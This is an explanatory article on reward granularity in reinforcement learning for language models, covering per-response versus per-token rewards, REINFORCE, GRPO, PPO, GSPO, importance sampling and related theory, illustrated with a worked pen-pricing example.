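# Rewards per Response, per Sentence and per Token in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

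## What is the difference between rewarding a whole response and rewarding each token?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software samples one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it samples a special end token. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities by trial and error. The model produces a response, something outside the model gives it a score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

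Usually the model gets only one reward, at the end, which provides little information about a long text. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts an answer to a grade-school maths problem at roughly 500 tokens and an answer to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents, which are models that work through many turns with tools, write far more. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Everything the model produces before the reward is a trajectory, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a trajectory caused its reward. One approach is to score smaller pieces. The granularity of the reward is the size of the piece that gets its own score.

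For example, a prompt might say that a shop sells pens in boxes of 12, at 2 dollars a pen, and ask for the price of three boxes. The model answers: "There are 3 × 12 = 36 pens. At 2 dollars each that is 62 dollars. The price is 62 dollars." The first sentence is right. The second is wrong, because 36 times 2 is 72, and the third repeats the error in the final answer. The reward is 0, whereas a correct answer would have earned 1.

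### How a reward changes the probabilities

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule for picking the next token, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$. The standard tool is the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the weights:

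$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits such expressions into two parts. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes a given token more likely, and the number multiplying it measures how good the outcome was.

With a reward of 0, the pen answer would contribute nothing to the update. In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing it on average. If the pen answer is the only wrong one of four sampled answers, the average reward is 0.75 and the pen answer gets a weight of −0.75. The update then pushes down the probability of every token in it, including the correct "36".

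The expectation in the formula is over text that the current policy writes, so each update strictly requires fresh samples. Training on such samples is called on-policy. Lambert notes that large systems are only approximately on-policy, because they generate text and update weights on separate machines, and the text often comes from a slightly older version of the policy. Offline training learns from a fixed, stored dataset, regardless of who or what wrote it.

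The reward usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a trained model that scores text in place of a human judge. A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. In the pens example, a verifier extracts the final "62", compares it with the correct answer, 72, and returns 0 without checking the first two sentences.

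### Two descriptions of the same process

The bandit description, named after the one-armed bandit in a casino, treats the whole response as one action. Given a prompt, the model generates a response and receives a single reward. *REBEL* (2024) points out that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>141</sup> possible responses of 30 tokens.

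The other description is a token-level Markov decision process, a chain of decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set it out as follows. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition consists of appending that token. Nothing about the transition is random. A robot's gripper can slip, but a string with "62" added to it is always the same string. (That holds for a single response. In a task with many turns, web pages and program outputs arrive in between, and Zhang accordingly treats the transitions as random and the state as only partly visible.)

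Rewarding the whole response and rewarding each token give the same gradient if the only reward comes at the end. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so making the response more likely means making each of its tokens more likely, all with the same weight. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that this equivalence still holds with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, as long as there is no discounting.

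Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every step of delay. It is routine in other kinds of reinforcement learning, but at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 tokens away would be scaled to about 0.00004 of its original value. Training on language normally sets $\gamma = 1$. Lambert justifies this by arguing that the reward is for the finished response, so there is no principled reason to give the early tokens less weight.

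The token-level description allows a reward at every token and an estimate, after every prefix, of the reward still to come. The bandit description has neither, and *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) observes that it therefore leaves no room for feedback on individual tokens. Common practice combines the two descriptions. The classic method learns its reward as if for a bandit and then optimises token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues call a contradiction.

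Rewarding a whole response with a single final score suited the data people had. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), machine translation researchers were already treating a full translated sentence as one action before large language models existed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained a reward model on human judgements and gave each response one score, and InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, made that method standard. Annotators compared whole responses, so the reward model learned to score whole responses. Learning from preferences doesn't require a single final score, though. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that in earlier work on control tasks, it could spread reward over the steps that often occur in preferred trajectories. Language models were later trained on checkable answers, a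 method the Tülu 3 project named "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek scaled up in its R1 model. A program replaced the reward model, but the score stayed at the end because the program could check only the final answer.

### Return, value and advantage

Let $r_t$ be the reward at token $t$ and $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ the state just before that token. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the standard definitions, which without discounting read:

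$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k, \qquad V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad A(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, y_t] - V(s_t)$$

The return $G_t$ is the reward still to come in one particular trajectory. The value $V$ is its average over all the ways the current policy might continue from that point. The advantage $A$ is how much better or worse things look once a particular token has been chosen. Because appending a token is deterministic, the advantage simplifies to

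$$A(s_t, y_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When the only reward is a final 0 or 1, the value of a prefix is the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. A token's advantage is how much it changes that probability. Suppose (the figures are invented) the model gets the pen question right 80% of the time. Its chances rise to 90% after the correct first sentence and are still 90% after "that is". The next token is "62", counted as one token for simplicity, and the chances drop to 5%. They don't drop to zero because the model could still correct the mistake, though in this response it doesn't.

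So the first sentence has a total advantage of +0.10, the "62" has −0.85, and the rest of the answer has −0.05. These add up to −0.80, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 0.80 expected at the start. In principle, a single reward at the end can define a different advantage for every token, but nobody knows the values, so they have to be estimated.

This estimate, called a value function, is easy to confuse with a reward model because both turn text into a number. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a value function estimates the final reward from an unfinished one. That estimate depends on which model will write the rest, since a stronger model would be more likely to recover after "At 2 dollars each that is 62".

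### Where the reward sits

Under trajectory-level scoring, the pen answer has one reward, on its last token. Sentence-level scoring gives each sentence its own, and token-level scoring each token. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the three look like this:

| Scoring | "There are 3 × 12 = 36 pens." | "At 2 dollars each that is 62 dollars." | "The price is 62 dollars." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level | no score | no score | 0, on the last token |
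| Sentence-level | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Token-level | 1 on every token | 0 on "62", 1 on the others | 0 or 1 on "62", 1 on the others |

"The price is 62 dollars" could score 0 or 1 because it is false but follows correctly from the sentence before it. A scorer that checks whether each sentence is true will give it 0, and one that checks only for new mistakes will give it 1. A single final score doesn't require choosing between these two standards.

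A reward is sparse if it is zero at almost every step and dense if it arrives at most steps. The trajectory-level reward is as sparse as possible, the token-level reward is fully dense, and the sentence-level reward falls in between. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) uses "sentence-level" for a single score on the whole response.

### A dense penalty around a sparse reward

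Anyone who prints out the rewards from a typical run of training on human preferences will find a number at every token, which looks like dense reward. Nearly all of it is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Trainers add this penalty to stop the model from wandering into strange text that happens to score well. It compares the current policy with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and Shen and colleagues write the resulting reward as

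$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \; + \; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Its expected value is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, hence the common name "KL penalty".) *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* defined it for the response as a whole. It splits over the tokens with nothing left over, again because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

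The penalty does not measure whether a token is correct. If the starting model was just as likely to write "62", the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the mistake is not penalised. If training has made the correct "36" more likely, "36" is penalised. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) describes another side effect, in which discounting later rewards makes value estimates near the start of a text reflect mainly the penalties to come and little of the task reward. According to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty. Without it, every token before the last has a reward of exactly zero.

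### What "token-level" can refer to

The difference between rewarding a whole response and rewarding each token can refer to three separate choices: which unit receives a score, which unit gets its own advantage estimate, and how the trainer adds up the loss, the quantity that the weight updates reduce. A method can be token-level in one of these respects and not in another.

Two widely used algorithms, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), can both start from one score for the whole response, and both compute the loss token by token. A method with a "token-level loss" may therefore still use a single reward for the whole response. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, while GRPO computes one advantage for the response and copies it to every token.

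The way the trainer averages the loss still affects how much each token counts. Lambert takes a batch of two responses, four and seven tokens long, with the same advantage. If the trainer averages within each response first and then across the two, each token of the short response carries 1/8 of the total weight and each token of the long one 1/14. If the trainer pools all eleven tokens, each carries 1/11. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, explains that the first scheme can favour brevity, since short correct answers get larger updates, and that it penalises long wrong answers too little. *ARLArena* (2026), which studies agents over many turns, distinguishes four such schemes. Under all of them the pen answer has the same single reward of 0, and only the weight on each token changes.

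## How does one reward at the end reach every token?

The simplest way to turn one final score into an update for every token is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses, each counted by its probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

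The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling. With the logarithm split over the tokens and a baseline $b$ subtracted, a single sampled response contributes

$$\hat g = \big(R(x,y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The bracket stands outside the sum, so every token gets the same weight, whatever it contributed to the result.

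The baseline $b$ adds no bias because probabilities always sum to 1. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the gradient of that constant sum, which is zero, and multiplying it by $b$ still gives zero. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for each token, provided the baseline at a given position does not depend on the token sampled there.

### One group of four answers

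Suppose the model answers the pen question four times. The first answer, which contains "62", fails, the next two reach 72, and the fourth fails in a different way, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 0. Two common methods compute the baseline from these four rewards.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the other responses, and its weight is its own reward minus that baseline. The "62" answer has a reward of 0 and a baseline of (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, so its weight is −0.67. The weight of a correct answer is 1 − 0.33, or +0.67.

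GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the failed answers get −1 and the correct ones +1. Under either method, "There are 3 × 12 = 36 pens" gets the same negative weight as the sentence with the mistake.

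Tokens with equal weight don't always change equally in probability. Li and colleagues calculate that the squared size of a token's gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores shrinks as the model becomes more certain. In a choice between two tokens, it is 0.5 if the sampled token had a probability of 50% and 0.0002 if it had 99%. If the model was nearly sure of "36", the failed answer barely changes that token's probability. If it was as unsure of "36" as of "62", the failed answer affects the correct step as strongly as the wrong one.

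Dividing by the standard deviation matters more in lopsided groups. With rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1, the one successful answer gets +1 from RLOO and +1.73 from GRPO. If all four answers get the same reward, both methods give zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Builders of training systems therefore filter out such groups. *MintAct* (2026), a report on an agent that operates screens, describes this practice.

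### Why this works on average

The correct first sentence also appears in answers that succeed. In the earlier invented figures, the model solves the pen problem 80% of the time, and 90% of the time once it has written that sentence. With a baseline of 0.8, out of 100 answers that open this way, 90 succeed and get a weight of +0.2 each, while 10 fail and get −0.8 each. The average weight is +0.10, which equals the first sentence's advantage. Training therefore makes the sentence more likely overall, although each failed answer makes it less likely.

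For "62" the chance of success is 5%, so the average weight is 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75. Its true advantage is −0.85. The gap of 0.10 arises because the baseline is 0.8 while the value at that point is 0.9. Every other token the model could have chosen there has the same gap, so it cancels. In general, for any state $s_t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t, y_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big]$$

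On average, REINFORCE therefore follows the true token advantages without computing them, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Li and colleagues point out that the sum of the per-token gradient terms behaves like a random walk, so its variance grows with the length of the response, and the final reward then multiplies the whole sum. They link the resulting surges in gradient size to training runs that improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse.

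The usual remedy is to take more samples and smaller steps. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, describe low learning rates and thousands of generations per update as common practice. When they used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, GRPO collapsed. Li and colleagues instead gave each token position its own baseline, with the most weight on responses that had the largest accumulated gradients. With four responses per prompt, this method matched the performance of groups of 32 and cut token use by more than 65%.

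### PPO and the learned value function

PPO takes a different route to the advantage. Alongside the policy, it trains a second network to estimate the value $V(s_t)$ of each prefix. The change in this estimate from one token to the next is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the value estimates were perfect, $\delta_t$ would itself be an unbiased estimate of the token's advantage. They never are, so Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding up later errors too, with shrinking weights:

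$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far to trust the value network. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate change counts. At $\lambda = 1$ and with no discounting, the intermediate values cancel and leave the actual final reward minus $V(s_t)$. Here are the advantages for the pen answer, treating each piece as one step and using the true values of 0.80 at the start, 0.90 after the first sentence and 0.05 after "62":

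| $\lambda$ | Correct first sentence | "62" | Rest of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.34 | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.90 | −0.05 |

With $\lambda = 1$, PPO blames the correct first sentence almost as much as the mistake, much as REINFORCE does. It still spares the text after the mistake, because the expected reward had already fallen. Only a lower $\lambda$ clears the first sentence, and then the result depends on the value network being right. (A lower $\lambda$ also makes the final reward fade on its way back through a long response.)

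Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise, because more samples reduce noise but a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however many samples it gets. Still, some bias was worth accepting in their experiments with simulated walking robots. Ahmadian and colleagues tested the trade-off on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained for helpful and harmless replies. The reward fell each time they lowered $\lambda$, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Across their datasets and models, plain REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its output. They think this is because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are far less noisy than those of a randomly initialised network.

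Those tasks were chat and summarisation, with much shorter responses than today's reasoning models write, so the result may not hold over tens of thousands of tokens. *DeepSeekMath* also gives two practical reasons to drop the value network, as GRPO does. The network is usually about as large as the policy, so dropping it saves memory, and it is hard to train the network to be accurate at every token when only the last one gets a reward.

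### When the text comes from an older policy

Updating the whole response is the same as updating its tokens as long as the policy hasn't changed since it generated the text. It usually has changed, because trainers split a large batch of responses into mini-batches and update the weights after each one. Asynchronous systems add more delay between generating a response and training on it, because they keep generating text while the weights change.

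The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each sample by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it. PPO and GRPO apply it token by token, with the ratio $w_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, and maximise

$$\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy too far on old data. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipped objective stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability is 20% higher than it was under the old policy that sampled it.

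However, the reward is for the whole response, and *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) explains that the exact correction for a response is the product of all its token ratios. A single token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token but leaves out how likely the current policy was to produce the tokens before it. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a correct gradient also needs a factor for that likelihood.

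Using the full product is rarely practical because a few responses would dominate the update. If each of a response's 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004.

### GSPO: one ratio for the response

In July 2025 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba argued that token-level ratios were the wrong tool. According to Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, while GRPO has only one sampled token at each position, so its ratios mostly add noise. They proposed that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses one sequence-level ratio, meaning one for the whole response:

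$$s(\theta) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example where 1,000 tokens each became 1% more likely, it is 1.01 instead of 21,000. GSPO keeps GRPO's group-based advantage, gives every token in a response the same weight and clips the response as a unit. It also used a far narrower clipping range in the team's experiments, with an upper limit of 1.0004 compared with 1.27 for GRPO. If the response in the example were correct, GSPO would therefore discard all 1,000 tokens and GRPO would discard none.

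GSPO clipped a share of tokens about 100 times larger than GRPO did, yet learned more from the same amount of computation. The model was a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay, a technique the team needed to train such a model with GRPO, which records the experts used earlier and forces the network to use them again.

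It is less clear that the gains come from the ratio itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on a model of the same size that kept GSPO's clipping but removed its importance weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from clipping. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* points out that clipping whole responses discards well-behaved tokens along with the rest, and that averaging can hide large shifts at a few positions.

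The case for sequence-level ratios is stronger for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text in any order and so have no natural probability for each next token. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, found the raw sequence ratio unusable because its logarithm grows with length. Dividing the logarithm by the length, as GSPO does, made training work. On Sudoku puzzles, their token-level version became unstable and collapsed, while the sequence-level version kept improving.

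### The token-level loss as an approximation

Five months after GSPO, the Qwen team gave a justification for the token-level loss it had criticised. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, start from the exact objective, in which the product of the token ratios multiplies the reward. If the two policies are close, each ratio is $1 + d_t$ for some small $d_t$, and

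$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + d_t) = 1 + \sum_t d_t + \sum_{i<j} d_i d_j + \cdots \;\approx\; 1 + \sum_{t} d_t$$

Dropping the products of two or more small numbers turns the product into a sum. The gradient of that sum, multiplied by the reward, is exactly the gradient of a token-level objective:

$$\mathcal{J}^{\text{token}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\, R(x,y)\Big]$$

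Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as the text-generating software actually ran it. A loss over tokens therefore approximates the reward for the whole response to first order, and it needs no reward for individual tokens.

The longer the response, the smaller the deviations $d_t$ must be for the approximation to hold. With 1,000 tokens and every $d_t$ at 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With every $d_t$ at 0.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Real deviations partly cancel because some are positive and some negative, but they must still be smaller in longer responses.

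Two things push the ratios away from 1, and the paper separates them as two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{training–inference discrepancy}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{policy staleness}}$$

Staleness is the change in the weights since the model wrote the text. The discrepancy exists even with identical weights, because the program that generates text and the one that computes gradients use different low-level routines and sometimes different numerical precision. They therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they may even route the same token to different experts. The approximation holds only if both factors stay near 1.

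The team tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The training set had 4,096 maths problems with checkable answers, and the test set had 90 competition problems with 32 attempts at each. The team deliberately made the discrepancy large by generating text at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit.

When each update used fresh responses, the plain policy gradient with a correction for the discrepancy was the most stable version and scored highest. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. Dividing each response's loss by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores, which fits the theory because this division breaks the approximation.

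The team then generated larger batches and split each into two, four or eight mini-batches, with one update per mini-batch, so the later mini-batches came from an increasingly outdated policy. Leaving out either clipping or Routing Replay now made training collapse early. With two updates per batch, it was better to replay the experts that the training software had chosen, and with four or eight, the experts used during generation. Once training was stable, the different settings reached similar peak scores.

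The length result raises doubts about GSPO, whose gradient also divides by length, but these experiments did not include GSPO. Zheng and colleagues left clipping by the whole response to future work. They also left out PPO and other methods with a value model, because they had found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to build reliable value models in a general and scalable way. The experiments therefore compare ways of spreading one advantage over all tokens, and don't test whether giving each token its own advantage would work better.

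### What training reports from 2026 use

Most developers who published their methods in 2026 kept the single reward and the token-level ratio. In *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026), every retained token of a multi-turn conversation gets the same advantage, but each has its own ratio because the weights may change while the model is still writing. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss that counts every token equally and has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and presents both choices as standard in recent open systems.

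The reports differ mainly in how they handle extreme ratios. *MintAct* caps each token's ratio at 2. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), from NVIDIA, uses a similar cap to train a model for olympiad proofs. Mellum2's developers drop a token if its ratio falls outside a set range. *GLM-5* (2026) describes upper and lower limits on token ratios for long coding and search tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) discards samples that have drifted too far and treats the rest as if they were fresh, without weighting them. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, uses GSPO throughout on the grounds that token ratios become unstable over long trajectories.

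*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compares GRPO with and without asynchronous generation. The asynchronous version was 2 to 35 points worse on all sixteen scores. Dropping tokens whose deviation was an outlier relative to the model's uncertainty at that point recovered most of the lost points.

Value networks have also returned in training for agent tasks. GRPO must wait for every response in a group, and in agent tasks a few take far longer than the rest. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method, SAO, that needs only one response per prompt and takes its baseline from a value network. To make that network reliable, the developers first trained it on a large separate dataset, then froze its attention layers during reinforcement learning.

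*Li²SAO* (2026) rebuilt SAO without the pretrained value model and compared it with GRPO. GRPO did better on single-answer reasoning, and the value-based method did better on agent tasks with many turns, although it started slowly while its value model was still poor. To address this, *Li²SAO* begins with group-based advantages and switches to generalized advantage estimation once the value model has learned enough. GRPO and the value-based method also differ in how many responses they draw per prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain on agent tasks comes from having a separate advantage for each token.

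## What does a learner lose when it sees only the final reward?

Theorists have given seemingly contradictory answers, from "nothing" to "exponentially much". Their theorems concern different things: how many responses a learner must try before it finds the best one, whether its updates are right on average, how much one label can convey, and how much stored data it needs.

### Searching for the best response

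The largest gap comes from a search problem in *DPO Meets PPO*. The learner submits responses of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and has to find the one with the highest score. A response's score is the logarithm of the probability that a strong model $\pi^*$ gives it. With response-level feedback the learner sees only this score, while with token-level feedback it also sees the log-probability of each token.

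A learner that sees only total rewards may have to try all $A^H$ responses, because a bad score for one response gives no information about the others. With token scores, it can rule out many responses at once. Suppose the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. A text's probability can only fall as the text gets longer, so once a prefix drops below $A^{-\xi}$, the learner can discard every response that starts with it. The paper puts the number of trials needed with token scores at $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$.

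With 10 possible tokens, responses of 5 tokens and $\xi = 1$, the best response has a probability of at least 0.1. A learner may need $10^5$ = 100,000 trials if it sees only response scores, and $10^2$ = 100 if it sees token scores. If the first token of a trial has a probability of 0.03, no response that starts with it can reach 0.1, so that one trial rules out 10,000 responses.

The figure of 100 is too low, although the gap remains after correcting it. At $\xi = 0$, for example, one response is certain and the formula gives 10 trials. But each of the five positions has nine wrong tokens, so an unlucky learner will try all 45 before succeeding on its 46th trial. The proof leaves out that the learner may have to rule out prefixes at every position, which can multiply the count by up to about $H$. For $\xi = 1$, the corrected count is at most 370.

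This result depends more on the assumptions than on the arithmetic. The token scores are exact and come from the policy that the learner is trying to find. If a real scorer wrongly gave a good opening a low score, the learner would discard the best response with it. The learner also never generalises, so a high score for "The price is 72 dollars" doesn't help it with "It costs 72 dollars". Finally, it starts with no knowledge of the problem, whereas a model that already solves the pen problem 80% of the time will usually see a correct answer on its first try.

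Even the smaller number, $A^{\xi+1}$, is impractically large for realistic vocabularies and response lengths. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the best response has 1,000, each with a probability of 90%. The response then has a probability of about 10<sup>−46</sup>, which makes $\xi$ about 9.7. This is far below $H$, as the paper expects, but $A^{\xi+1}$ is still about 10<sup>50</sup>. The theorem shows that token scores can make an exhaustive search much shorter, but training a pretrained model is not an exhaustive search.

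### The right update on average

In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) assume that every token has a true reward $r_k$ that nobody can observe, and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards. They prove that a trainer can use the response score alone to compute an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient for the hidden token rewards.

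The proof extends the argument about baselines. If the trainer knew the token rewards, it would weight token $t$ by the return $G_t$, the reward from that token onwards. With only the total it uses

$$R(x,y) = \underbrace{\sum_{k<t} r_k}_{\text{settled before token } t} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \ge t} r_k}_{G_t}$$

The first part does not depend on which token the model picks at position $t$, so it acts as a baseline and contributes zero on average. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO give every token the same weight, and by this argument they still follow the hidden token rewards on average. (The formal result is for the plain gradient on fresh samples, without clipping.)

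The theorem requires the final score to equal the sum of the rewards for each step. A verifier that awards 1 for a correct "72" reached through two mistakes that cancel doesn't meet this condition. Training then optimizes the verifier's score, even where it doesn't reflect the quality of the steps.

An unbiased estimate would be right if the trainer averaged it over endlessly many responses. The theorem puts no limit on variance, which measures how far single estimates stray from that average. Suppose a response has 100 sentences, and the model writes a good or a bad version of each with equal chance. A good sentence earns 1 and a bad one 0. If the last sentence has its own score, the trainer subtracts the average of 0.5 and gives a good version a weight of +0.5 every time. If the trainer has only the total, it subtracts the average of 50, and the weight also includes the random variation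 of the other 99 sentences, which has a standard deviation of about 5. A good last sentence still gets exactly +0.5 on average, but its weight is positive in 50% of responses, zero in 8% and negative in 42%.

He and colleagues point out that GRPO and RLOO use one baseline for every position, although in reasoning tasks a good partial answer has a much higher expected score than a bad one. They derive that a near-optimal baseline is the expected score given the text so far, which PPO's value network is trained to estimate. They therefore predict that PPO could outperform GRPO if its value network starts out accurate enough. That condition is hard to meet, and REINFORCE-style training beat PPO in the chat experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues.

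### How much a pass-or-fail label can convey

Averaging over more responses reduces the noise, but each response brings only one more label. A pass-or-fail label conveys at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward carries an average of 0.72 bits of information for a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, and 0.08 bits for one that it solves 1% of the time. Identifying one faulty token among 30,000 takes about 15 bits. The response itself adds no outside information, because the model wrote it.

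In supervised learning, the model learns the correct next token at every position. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains that supervised learning therefore provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while policy gradient methods provide a roughly constant amount per episode, however long it is. With episodes of thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning takes in about 1,000 times less information per token. The essay *bits per sample* adds that a long response takes far more computation than a single training token and, for most of training, also provides much less information, so the two disadvantages multiply.

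The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4's storage capacity at about 3 bits per token of training text. If a model absorbed that much from each token, it would learn 90,000 bits from a 30,000-token text, but at most one bit from a pass-or-fail label on a response of the same length.

Thinking Machines Lab used this argument to predict that reinforcement learning would need very few trainable weights. It tested the prediction with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. The lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, which gives about 320,000 rewards and so at most about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest possible add-on, with about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. This fits the prediction but tests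 it only loosely, because 3 million parameters can hold far more than 320,000 bits. The lab also calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million training episodes.

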